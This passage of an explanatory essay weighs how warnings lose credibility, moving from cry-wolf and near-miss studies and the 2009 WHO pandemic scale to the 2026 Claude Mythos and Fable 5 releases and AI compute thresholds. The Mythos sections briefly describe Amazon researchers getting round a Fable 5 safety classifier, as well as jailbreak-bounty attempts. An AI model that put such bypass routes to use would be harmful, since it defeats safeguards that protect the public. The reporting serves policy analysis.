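Trust rose as false alarms became rarer, a modest cry-wolf effect, but compliance did not simply follow trust. Players said they trusted the aid that warned least often at least as much as any other, yet its advice had no effect on them, perhaps because it had given no warning on 11 of the 18 nights when the roads froze. A forecaster who waits for near-certainty can therefore avoid false alarms and still have no influence. Among players who saw no probabilities, a small increase in the threshold, from 20 to 30 percent, made no significant difference to trust, compliance or decision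 quality.

Showing the probability helped more. When the aid used the best threshold, 20 percent, players who also saw the chance of freezing had a compliance score of 1.20, against 1.11 for those who saw only the advice. The expected cost of their choices was $991 a night, against $1,050 for the advice-only group. They also trusted the forecasts more (2.83 against 2.42), though the difference was just short of statistical significance. Across all the groups that received advice, the difference in trust was smaller but significant (2.74 against 2.49). Even with probabilities, average trust in the aid was not very high. In an earlier version of the game, LeClerc found that players who started with poor forecasts did not recover their trust when the forecasts improved.

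Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, offer a reason why numbers help. They had 240 students play 100 rounds of a game in which each player either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens. Depending on the group, players learned the probability of the loss, received a flat recommendation, got both, or got neither. Recommendations were better at keeping players on the course that was best by default, while probabilities were better at getting them to change course when they needed to. Bolton and Katok attribute this to the false certainty of a recommendation. A player who is told to pay and then sees no loss feels misled, whereas a player told that the chance of a loss is 80 percent knows it may not happen. Players who got both had most of the benefits of each. A general explanation of how the recommendations were made was a poor substitute for the numbers.

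AI developers mostly announce whether a model has reached the High level without giving a probability. The experiments suggest that they would lose less credibility if they gave one, but a low number can discourage action that is worth taking. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, when the chance of freezing was around 17 to 23 percent, high enough to justify salt, players who saw that number salted less often than players who saw only a temperature. A probability would also be harder to check for AI than for weather. Forecasters can check a 20 percent forecast against thousands of past nights, but AI developers have no such record for the chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon, so a precise figure could mislead as badly as a warning without a probability.

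### Escapes by luck

People may relax as much after a near miss as after a false alarm, even though only the false alarm shows that the danger was absent that time. According to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, near misses "look to most people like false alarms" until something bad happens.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested this on students and on NASA employees and contractors. Participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failed one, or one that escaped failure only by chance. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. In further studies, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the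 odds of failure.

*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found the same pattern with natural disasters. People who knew of an earlier lucky escape were less likely to buy flood insurance. In a second study they were less willing to evacuate from a hurricane, even when the stated probability of damage varied. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reported that specialists in risk and natural disasters responded like everybody else, and that some participants chose no insurance.

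The effect depends on how people think of the event. Dillon distinguishes a "resilient" near miss, which people remember as a disaster they avoided, from a "vulnerable" one, remembered as a disaster that almost happened. A hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city can be either. People who see it as an escape prepare less for the next storm, while those who focus on the harm it nearly did are more likely to take precautions.

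Most of this research used imagined situations, but de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2023) studied a real one in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*. They interviewed 871 residents of flood-prone parts of Florida by telephone over five days in 2019, while the hurricane was approaching, and 255 of them again several months after it had missed the state. People reported less worry about flooding than they had felt during the threat. This fits the experiments but supports them only weakly, because it is sensible to worry less when no hurricane is on its way. The study also had no comparison group, since all the respondents had lived through the same near miss.

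The experiments may understate the problem for AI. Their participants relaxed even though they had information showing that chance had played a part. A developer whose model escaped misuse by luck would probably never find out, and would have even less reason to stay alert. If a developer does discover a close call, Dillon's distinction suggests that any report of it should emphasize what nearly happened. Reporting that a user got most of the way through a dangerous procedure before a filter stopped the conversation would probably keep people more careful than reporting that the safeguards had worked.

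### The influenza scale of 2009

An organisation can apply its threshold exactly as written and still lose credibility. In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) had a six-phase scale for pandemic influenza, and the upper phases were defined by how far a new virus had spread, not by how ill it made people. Phase 5 meant sustained outbreaks in the general population of at least two countries in one of WHO's regions. Phase 6, the highest, also required such outbreaks in at least one country in a different region.

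That spring a new strain of H1N1 influenza appeared in Mexico and the United States. WHO moved to phase 5 at the end of April. On 11 June WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, declared phase 6, with nearly 30,000 confirmed cases in 74 countries. She said in the same statement that the overwhelming majority of patients had mild symptoms and recovered quickly, often without treatment.

The virus had spread as widely as phase 6 required, so the declaration was correct by the scale's criteria. But many people took the top of an official scale to mean the greatest danger, and some governments had tied spending to it. Britain, for example, had vaccine contracts that took effect at phase 6. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than 6 million people. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths worldwide. Fatimah Dawood and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention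 later estimated the true number in the first year at roughly 150,000 to 575,000. That is comparable to an ordinary influenza season, although far more of the dead were under 65.

The backlash was severe. In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that promotes human rights, complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear. The *British Medical Journal* reported that drug companies had paid experts who helped to write WHO's pandemic guidance. Critics also pointed to a page on WHO's website that had described a pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" until May 2009, when WHO removed those words, a few weeks before it declared the pandemic. WHO replied that the words had never been part of the formal definition, but the timing made it look as though the definition had been loosened so that the virus would qualify.

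An independent committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, reviewed the episode and reported in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had swayed WHO's decisions, but it criticised the phases as needlessly complex and WHO for lacking a consistent way to measure and describe severity. It also warned that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. In 2013 WHO replaced the scale with four broader phases and separated them from national decisions, so that each country would act on its own assessment of the risk.

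The old scale measured spread, which was a reasonable way to decide when to start preparing. Officials can track spread early, while severity may stay uncertain for months, and vaccine makers need about half a year to produce doses in quantity. If WHO had waited for good data on deaths and the virus had been very deadly, the vaccine would have come too late. But the same number also had to serve as the public's guide to how frightened to be, and it could not serve both purposes. Capability thresholds for AI carry the same risk, since they too are based on a stand-in for harm and often have a label, such as "Critical", that describes the harm.

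The controversy clearly damaged WHO's reputation, but its effect on people's behaviour in later outbreaks is harder to establish because diseases differ in severity, speed and the politics around them.

### How many false alarms are too many

The evidence so far concerns how people respond to false alarms, but how they should respond is a separate question. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, points out that the boy in the fable was lying about the wolf, whereas people now accuse others of "crying wolf" for honest warnings of dangers that did not appear. Grace argues that if losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as responding to a false alarm, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. Grace would rather score those who give warnings on a long record of predictions than denounce them each time a danger fails to appear.

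The calculation assumes that false alarms and misses harm the same people. In the fable, the shepherd loses the flock if the wolf comes, while the neighbours mostly lose sleep. To the neighbours, an attack might be only ten times as bad as a wasted trip up the hill, so they would be right to stay in bed when the chance of a wolf is 5 percent, even though the shepherd would be right to shout. With AI the positions are often reversed. A developer that delays a model bears most of the loss from a false alarm, while the public would suffer most of the harm from a miss, so a developer that considers only its own interests will warn too rarely.

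Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* discusses dangers that grow, using the example of a patient who wants to take an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 milligrams because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 milligrams, and later against 500, and each time the patient takes the dose, is fine and trusts the doctor less. Then the patient takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Each warning was reasonable because there was a limit and the next dose might have exceeded it. The patient's survival showed only that the limit was higher than the last dose. Alexander thinks warnings about AI follow this pattern, because AI must become powerful enough to be dangerous at some point and each new system brings that point closer.

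Past false alarms are still evidence about the person who raised them, and Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh it. Suppose that a good warner's alarms come true 20 percent of the time and a poor warner's 1 percent, and that you begin with no idea which sort you are dealing with. Five alarms in a row come to nothing. A good warner would have such a run with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and a poor one with probability 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. The chance that this is a good warner is now

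0.5 × 0.33 / (0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.26.

The fall in trust from 50 percent to about 26 percent is substantial and justified, but the sixth alarm still warrants a response. The chance that it is real is 0.26 × 20 percent plus 0.74 × 1 percent, or about 6 percent, down from 10.5 percent at the start. With Grace's costs, any chance above 1 percent is worth a response.

The drop in trust should be smaller if people acted on the alarms. If precautions stop half of all real dangers before anyone sees harm, even a good warner's alarms lead to visible harm only 10 percent of the time. Five alarms without visible harm are then less surprising, and trust falls to about 38 percent instead of 26 percent.

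Successive AI models are more like the doctor's rising doses, with each alarm concerning a stronger system than the last, but the calculation gives all five alarms the same chance of coming true. Suppose a good warner thinks that the first model has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster and that the chance doubles with each new model, to 2, 4, 8 and then 16 percent. If the warner is a poor one, the true chance stays at 1 percent. Five quiet releases in a row then have a probability of about 0.72 on the good warner's estimates and 0.95 if the warner is poor, so trust in the warner falls only to 43 percent.

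The good warner puts the sixth model's risk at 32 percent. Weighted by the remaining trust in the warner, the chance of disaster is about 14 percent, up from 1 percent for the first model, when the warner had a clean record. Someone who looked only at the warner's record would have relaxed while the danger grew fourteenfold.

These figures are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that the risk doubles. That assumption needs evidence beyond the warner's word, such as tests showing that each new model can do more of what an attacker would need. Alexander excludes warnings that lack such a reason. For example, a commentator who predicts before every election that the winners will abolish democracy cannot claim that the danger rises each time, because nothing about elections makes it rise.

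A false alarm should also reduce trust more if the stated probability was high. In Alexander's example, you think the risk is negligible, the commentator puts it at 90 percent, and you trust both judgements equally, so you settle on 45 percent. After three uneventful elections, your estimate should fall to about 0.09 percent. If the commentator had said 2 percent, the same three elections would have changed your mind very little. Someone who gives low probabilities in advance can therefore raise many false alarms without losing much trust. OpenAI attached no probability to the misuses it feared from GPT-2, so no one can calculate how much trust it should have lost over that warning.

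## Claude Mythos in 2026: a second model withheld from the public

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it too attached no probability to its warning, but it offered evidence that outsiders could partly check. The general-purpose model had turned out to be exceptionally good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. *Project Glasswing* (2026), which introduced the model, predicted that such skills would soon spread, perhaps to people less committed to using them safely, and warned that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

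Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Its safety policy had no formal threshold for cyber capability, so the decision rested on the company's judgement. Anthropic said models of this class could reach ordinary users once it had safeguards able to detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable model.

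The main evidence was Anthropic's report of thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers had not known about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described a few that developers had already fixed. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

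Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes for many of the other flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a document that reveals nothing useful about the contents but lets Anthropic prove later that the document existed in exactly that form. Withholding the details protected users of the affected software, but readers had to take most of the count on trust. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* reported that 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched. It also reported that the company considered the model too dangerous to release publicly, though the Glasswing announcement does not use those words. OpenAI had been paraphrased the same way in 2019.

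### What outsiders made of the evidence

The most useful early check came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had access to the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take human professionals 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos that AISI tested in May finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

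These simulations had no active defenders, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the test to a footballer scoring against the world's worst goalkeeper. He told Scientific American that Mythos was "a big deal" but unlikely to be the end of the world. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology said a large share of cybersecurity professors thought the model was about what they had expected.

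Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in AI and cybersecurity, criticised the evidence as vague. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended Khlaaf's analysis and bet that the model was "probably not as bad as they say".

Anthropic answered part of this criticism on 22 May with an update on its scans of open-source software. Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly always from one of six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 of these by then. They found that 90.6 percent were real and 62.4 percent deserved the high or critical rating. These figures still did not show how much better Mythos was than existing tools.

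*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assessed the two skills in Anthropic's claim separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but other evidence also favours Mythos. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, described in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181.

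Epoch AI was much less sure that Mythos was a large advance in finding flaws. Newly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, said that some small open models could recognise several of Anthropic's showcase examples. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false positives. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos did better there than earlier AI tools.

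The thousands of flaws, Anthropic's most quotable evidence, therefore supported its claim about finding flaws, where Mythos's advantage was least clear. The stronger evidence concerned exploits, which a company can hardly publish before the flaws are fixed. Sceptics who looked only at curl and believers who looked only at the Firefox results could both have read their evidence correctly.

### Nine weeks to a public version

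In the May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such models. On 2 June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) repeated that the company had "yet to develop" the safeguards it needed. A week later Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public.

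On 9 June Anthropic launched two products built on one underlying model, which was slightly stronger than Mythos Preview. Claude Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards lifted, went only to the Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, or about most of biology and chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Some of those sessions were harmless, because Anthropic had set the classifiers cautiously.

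Anthropic had offered outsiders rewards for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would unlock a wide range of forbidden behaviour. More than 1,000 hours of attempts had produced none, although AISI had made progress towards one in brief testing. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. It admitted that it probably could not make any model fully resistant to them.

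Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly Anthropic had gone from considering all existing safeguards inadequate to releasing a model publicly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the company had confidentially filed papers for a stock market listing just over a week earlier. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic manager, told Nolan that the company chose the timing because it had become more confident in the safeguards.

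### The government's alarm

Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government imposed export controls on both models. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

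The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around one of Fable's safeguards. When they used it, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code to demonstrate the problem. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also interrupted more harmless programming work.

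The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported the terms set by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic had to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models, and Lutnick's department could reimpose the controls. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. By October Anthropic had a permanent system of restricted access, with three tiers that security professionals could apply for.

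If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the suspension was a clearer false alarm than anything the company had said in April. But Anthropic had the most reason to play the report down. It also said government testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, though this too is the company's account of their view. Technical alarm may not have been the government's only motive. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the government's relationship with Anthropic as already strained. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

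A threshold agreed beforehand might have helped both sides. Anthropic observed that governments had no shared standard for when a jailbreak should lead them to act, and it began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
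- how easily others could obtain it

The Amazon technique, by Anthropic's description, would have scored low on at least the first. Such a scale would still need a threshold above which a government may withdraw a product, and a company that drafts the scale has an interest in setting that threshold high.

### GPT-2 in the argument

Comparisons with GPT-2 began in the first weeks, since no major developer had withheld a model as too dangerous in the seven years between. The Decoder made the comparison at length and sided with Anthropic, because OpenAI had offered little evidence beyond samples of text, whereas Anthropic had found flaws in real systems and security specialists were seeing the same trend themselves. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux kernel, said that AI-written bug reports had recently gone from obvious rubbish to worth taking seriously. The Decoder also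 quoted Willison, who granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, "but in this case I expect their caution is warranted".

Marcus drew the opposite lesson after the June release, when a model that had been called too dangerous in April went on sale without catastrophe. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed out that several people behind the GPT-2 announcement now worked at Anthropic, including Jack Clark and the chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that they had used the same "scare, hype, release" routine for seven years. The linguist Emily Bender made a broader charge to the BBC. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her describing a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

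The warning did Anthropic no commercial harm. Martin said that organisations rarely lose money by predicting disaster, and Swire said the same incentive applied to security vendors and to the officers who buy from them. But a company can profit as easily from a true warning as from a false one, so Anthropic's motive doesn't show whether Mythos was dangerous. AISI had nothing to sell, and its results are better evidence than anyone's interpretation of Anthropic's intentions.

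It is harder to say whether the GPT-2 precedent made people less willing to listen, because no published survey appears to have measured this and the evidence consists of anecdotes like these. Marcus already distrusted AI companies and might have dismissed the warning even without the precedent. Official behaviour gives no sign of a cry-wolf effect. Within ten days of the announcement, German banks were consulting the authorities about Mythos and the Bank of England said that testing of AI risks had intensified. In June the American government responded more strongly than Anthropic thought reasonable.

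GPT-2 also should not have counted for much once test results existed, because a record of false alarms matters most when the listener has no other evidence. Suppose someone would have given the Mythos warning a 50 percent chance of being sound, but lowers that to 25 percent on remembering 2019. AISI then publishes results that are ten times as likely if the warning is sound as if it is not. This person's estimate rises to 77 percent, compared with 91 percent for someone who had never heard of GPT-2 and started at 50 percent. The gap shrinks from 25 points to 14, and more evidence of this kind would shrink it further.

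The complaint is often about AI safety advocates in general, not only about two companies. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said in late 2024 that they had a "crying wolf problem", because new systems kept coming out and the world had not ended. Around that time, someone publicly asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already failed. Nobody supplied one that met the person's admittedly high standard. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them sympathetic to AI safety, so this is weak evidence that no such predictions exist.

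Some replies cited calls for strict rules on models that now seem harmless. Such a call is not a prediction, but the public may not distinguish the two, and the person who made the request accepted that overly strict proposals had added to the impression of crying wolf. Some people offered GPT-2 as an example, but it fits the accusation poorly because OpenAI had never suggested that the model might end the world.

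### Was the April warning false?

Marcus's first argument, that two months had passed without disaster, is weak because only Anthropic and its chosen partners had the model during that time, and they were using it to repair software. His second argument is stronger, since there is reason to be suspicious of a danger that disappears just when a company wants to sell the product.

The model Anthropic put on sale in June was as capable as the one it had withheld in April, or slightly more so, but the public could use it only behind classifiers, and the version without cyber safeguards stayed restricted. This followed the plan Anthropic had described in April for eventually releasing such models to ordinary users. The company never withdrew its claim about what the model could do.

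Nobody outside Anthropic could tell when its condition had been met, because the company had not said how many hours of failed attacks, or what rate of blocked requests, would show that the safeguards were strong enough. By Anthropic's own account, the safeguards did not exist on 2 June and were "robust enough for a general release" on 9 June. They had presumably been close to ready for some time, since Anthropic says it doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch. But a company under pressure to release would have looked much the same from outside. OpenAI had likewise not said what would count as enough when it withheld GPT-2.

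The delay was also supposed to give defenders time, with mixed results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. But the volunteers who maintain much open-source software could not keep up. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Security researchers customarily give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Fable 5 came out 63 days after the April announcement, before that period had ended even for flaws reported on the first day.

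Most of the protection in June therefore had to come from the classifiers, so a quiet period afterwards would be better evidence about them than about the April warning. On 12 June Anthropic said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. By November Fortune was running headlines about "rogue AI" attacking bank accounts and about four major American systems that had broken within six days, but the headlines do not link these events to Mythos or Fable.

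Anthropic's warning can be tested more fairly once similar models are widely available. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so from December 2026, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If such models circulate freely and successful attacks do not increase, Anthropic will have overstated the danger, even though it described the capability correctly. Epoch AI, however, concluded that wide access to these skills would probably lead to many more successful attacks unless people patched their software much faster. For now, the evidence supports the warning about what Mythos could do, but does not show how much harm releasing it in April would have caused.

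### Warning a rival

Other developers also hear such a warning, and they have their own reason to doubt it, because a lab that persuades its competitors to slow down gains ground on them. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), analyses this problem with game theory. The model has two competing labs, each with a private system that gives early warning of danger. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

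The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis is a system's tendency to stay in its old state after conditions have changed. The labs fear losing their place in the race, so they set their risk thresholds too high to act on, and even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how fear of falling behind raises the level of risk at which a lab will stop. Suppose a lab would lose 100 in a disaster, 5 by carrying out a safety project that prevents it, and another 20 by stopping for the project while its rival continues. A lab acting alone should start the project only if the risk of disaster is above 25 percent. If both labs stop together, neither falls behind, and the project is worthwhile at any risk above 5 percent. At a risk of 15 percent, both labs would gain from stopping together, but neither will stop alone.

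The paper's second result is that sharing evidence can fail to solve the problem if a lab is selective, because disclosing only what makes the danger look severe may undermine trust in everything it shares. In the example, a rival that suspects exaggeration might treat a reported 15 percent as 4 percent and carry on. The paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

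Anthropic met that condition better in 2026 than most companies could. Google, a direct competitor, was a launch partner and could try the model. OpenAI was not a partner, which Willison regretted, but its own models were close enough in ability for it to judge whether the claims were plausible. However, a rival close enough to check a warning is usually close to building the same thing, so a warning may be most believable when little time is left to act on it.

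A warning can also do harm when it is believed. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a lab that can warn defenders only with verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. The evidence proves the danger, but a competitor may also learn from it how far the lab's research has advanced. If the evidence points to a strong enough competitive threat, the competitor sometimes makes its next investment sooner. Paying labs to report more dangers produces more warnings, and in one version of the model it also makes each warning more likely to speed up the competitor. The payment reduces the risk of accidents only if it is limited and the lab itself has little to lose from an accident.

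Both results are theoretical, and there is no evidence that the Mythos announcement sped up any other developer. OpenAI had reportedly finished the main training of its next model before Anthropic announced Mythos. But the April announcement combined a warning to defenders with benchmark scores showing Anthropic in the lead, as the second paper describes. According to that paper, adding a narrower, confidential channel alongside public warnings can greatly reduce the chance that each warning prompts a rival to speed up. In June, Anthropic promised to give the US government early access to its strongest models and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, which could serve as such a channel.

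## Lines drawn at the level of GPT-4: the 2023 pause letter and limits on training compute

Anthropic withheld Mythos because of what the model could do, but lawmakers have mostly used a cruder measure, training compute. Their thresholds date from 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest publicly available model. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union set its threshold at half that amount, and the United States set its at about five times that amount.

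### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's public release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter that now has 31,810 signatures. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training "AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for a government moratorium if the labs did not agree to pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

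The letter gave no way to measure a model's power. A lab could have trained a smaller model on better data and argued that it was not more powerful than GPT-4, and nobody could have settled the dispute from the text. The closest it came was a quotation from OpenAI, which had written that the most advanced projects might at some point need to limit the growth of compute. The signatories replied that this point was "now".

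The 2023 pause letter objected that labs were racing to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control, without the planning such systems required. It raised the risks as questions, asking whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate away all jobs or put control of civilisation at risk. It gave no date or probability for any of these, and it did not predict that a model slightly stronger than GPT-4 would cause harm. It set the limit at GPT-4 because that was the best model in existence when the letter was published.

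No leading lab paused training after the 2023 letter. But lawmakers were also looking for a way to describe models at or beyond the frontier, and they chose a threshold of training compute.

### What the compute thresholds trigger

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists the resulting duties, including notifying the European Commission, evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents.

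In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the American threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which no model on the market had reached. The order presented the figure as a stopgap, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished defining them.

The stopgap figure remained in use after the order ended. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) traces it through laws in California, New York and Illinois and a draft federal bill. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and Illinois's does so at about the same time. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the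 Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter: anything more powerful than GPT-4 | A halt to training for at least six months | Never took effect |
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ | Notification, model evaluations, measures against systemic risk, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| Executive Order 14110: 10²⁶ | Reports to the government on training plans, security of the weights and safety tests | Revoked January 2025 |
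| California SB 53: 10²⁶ | A transparency report for each new model; a published safety framework if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act: 10²⁶ | Safety frameworks and 72-hour incident reports if revenue exceeds $500 million | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: 10²⁶ | Similar duties for large developers, with annual audits from 2028 | Starts in January 2027 |
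| Great American AI Act: 10²⁶ | Would create a federal definition of a frontier model | Discussion draft |

The harms that these laws are meant to prevent are far more specific than their thresholds. According to the National Law Review's summary, California defines a catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Using 10²⁶ operations to train a model does not imply that the model could cause either.

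### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, with one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

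Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and let anyone download its weights. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU threshold, but less than half of the American one.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, requires an adjustment. It has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts" and sends each token through only 37 billion of them. The rest do no work on that token, so the formula uses 37 billion. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

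6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

This is about a third of the EU threshold. (Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get about 6 × 10²⁵ and put the model well above it.)

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 88.5 percent on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, and Llama scored 88.6 percent. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, V3 scored 90.2 percent and Llama 73.8 percent. The EU's presumption covers Llama but not V3, which has similar ability and took less than a tenth of the compute to train.

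Regulators can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a common training chip, would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10²⁵ operations in a week would take about 53,000 of them, and more in practice because chips do not always run at full speed. A company that rents out chips can measure a job of that size without seeing the customer's data or the model's design, so a regulator does not have to rely on the developer's word.

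### The drift in both directions

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. Two years contain three such halvings, so a capability that once took 10²⁵ operations would then take

10²⁵ × (1/2)³ = 1.25 × 10²⁴.

By this estimate, a developer could reach the same capability two years later with an eighth of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months for the time it takes the required compute to halve. The compute needed after two years would be about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP with a halving time of 5 months, and about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with one of 14 months.

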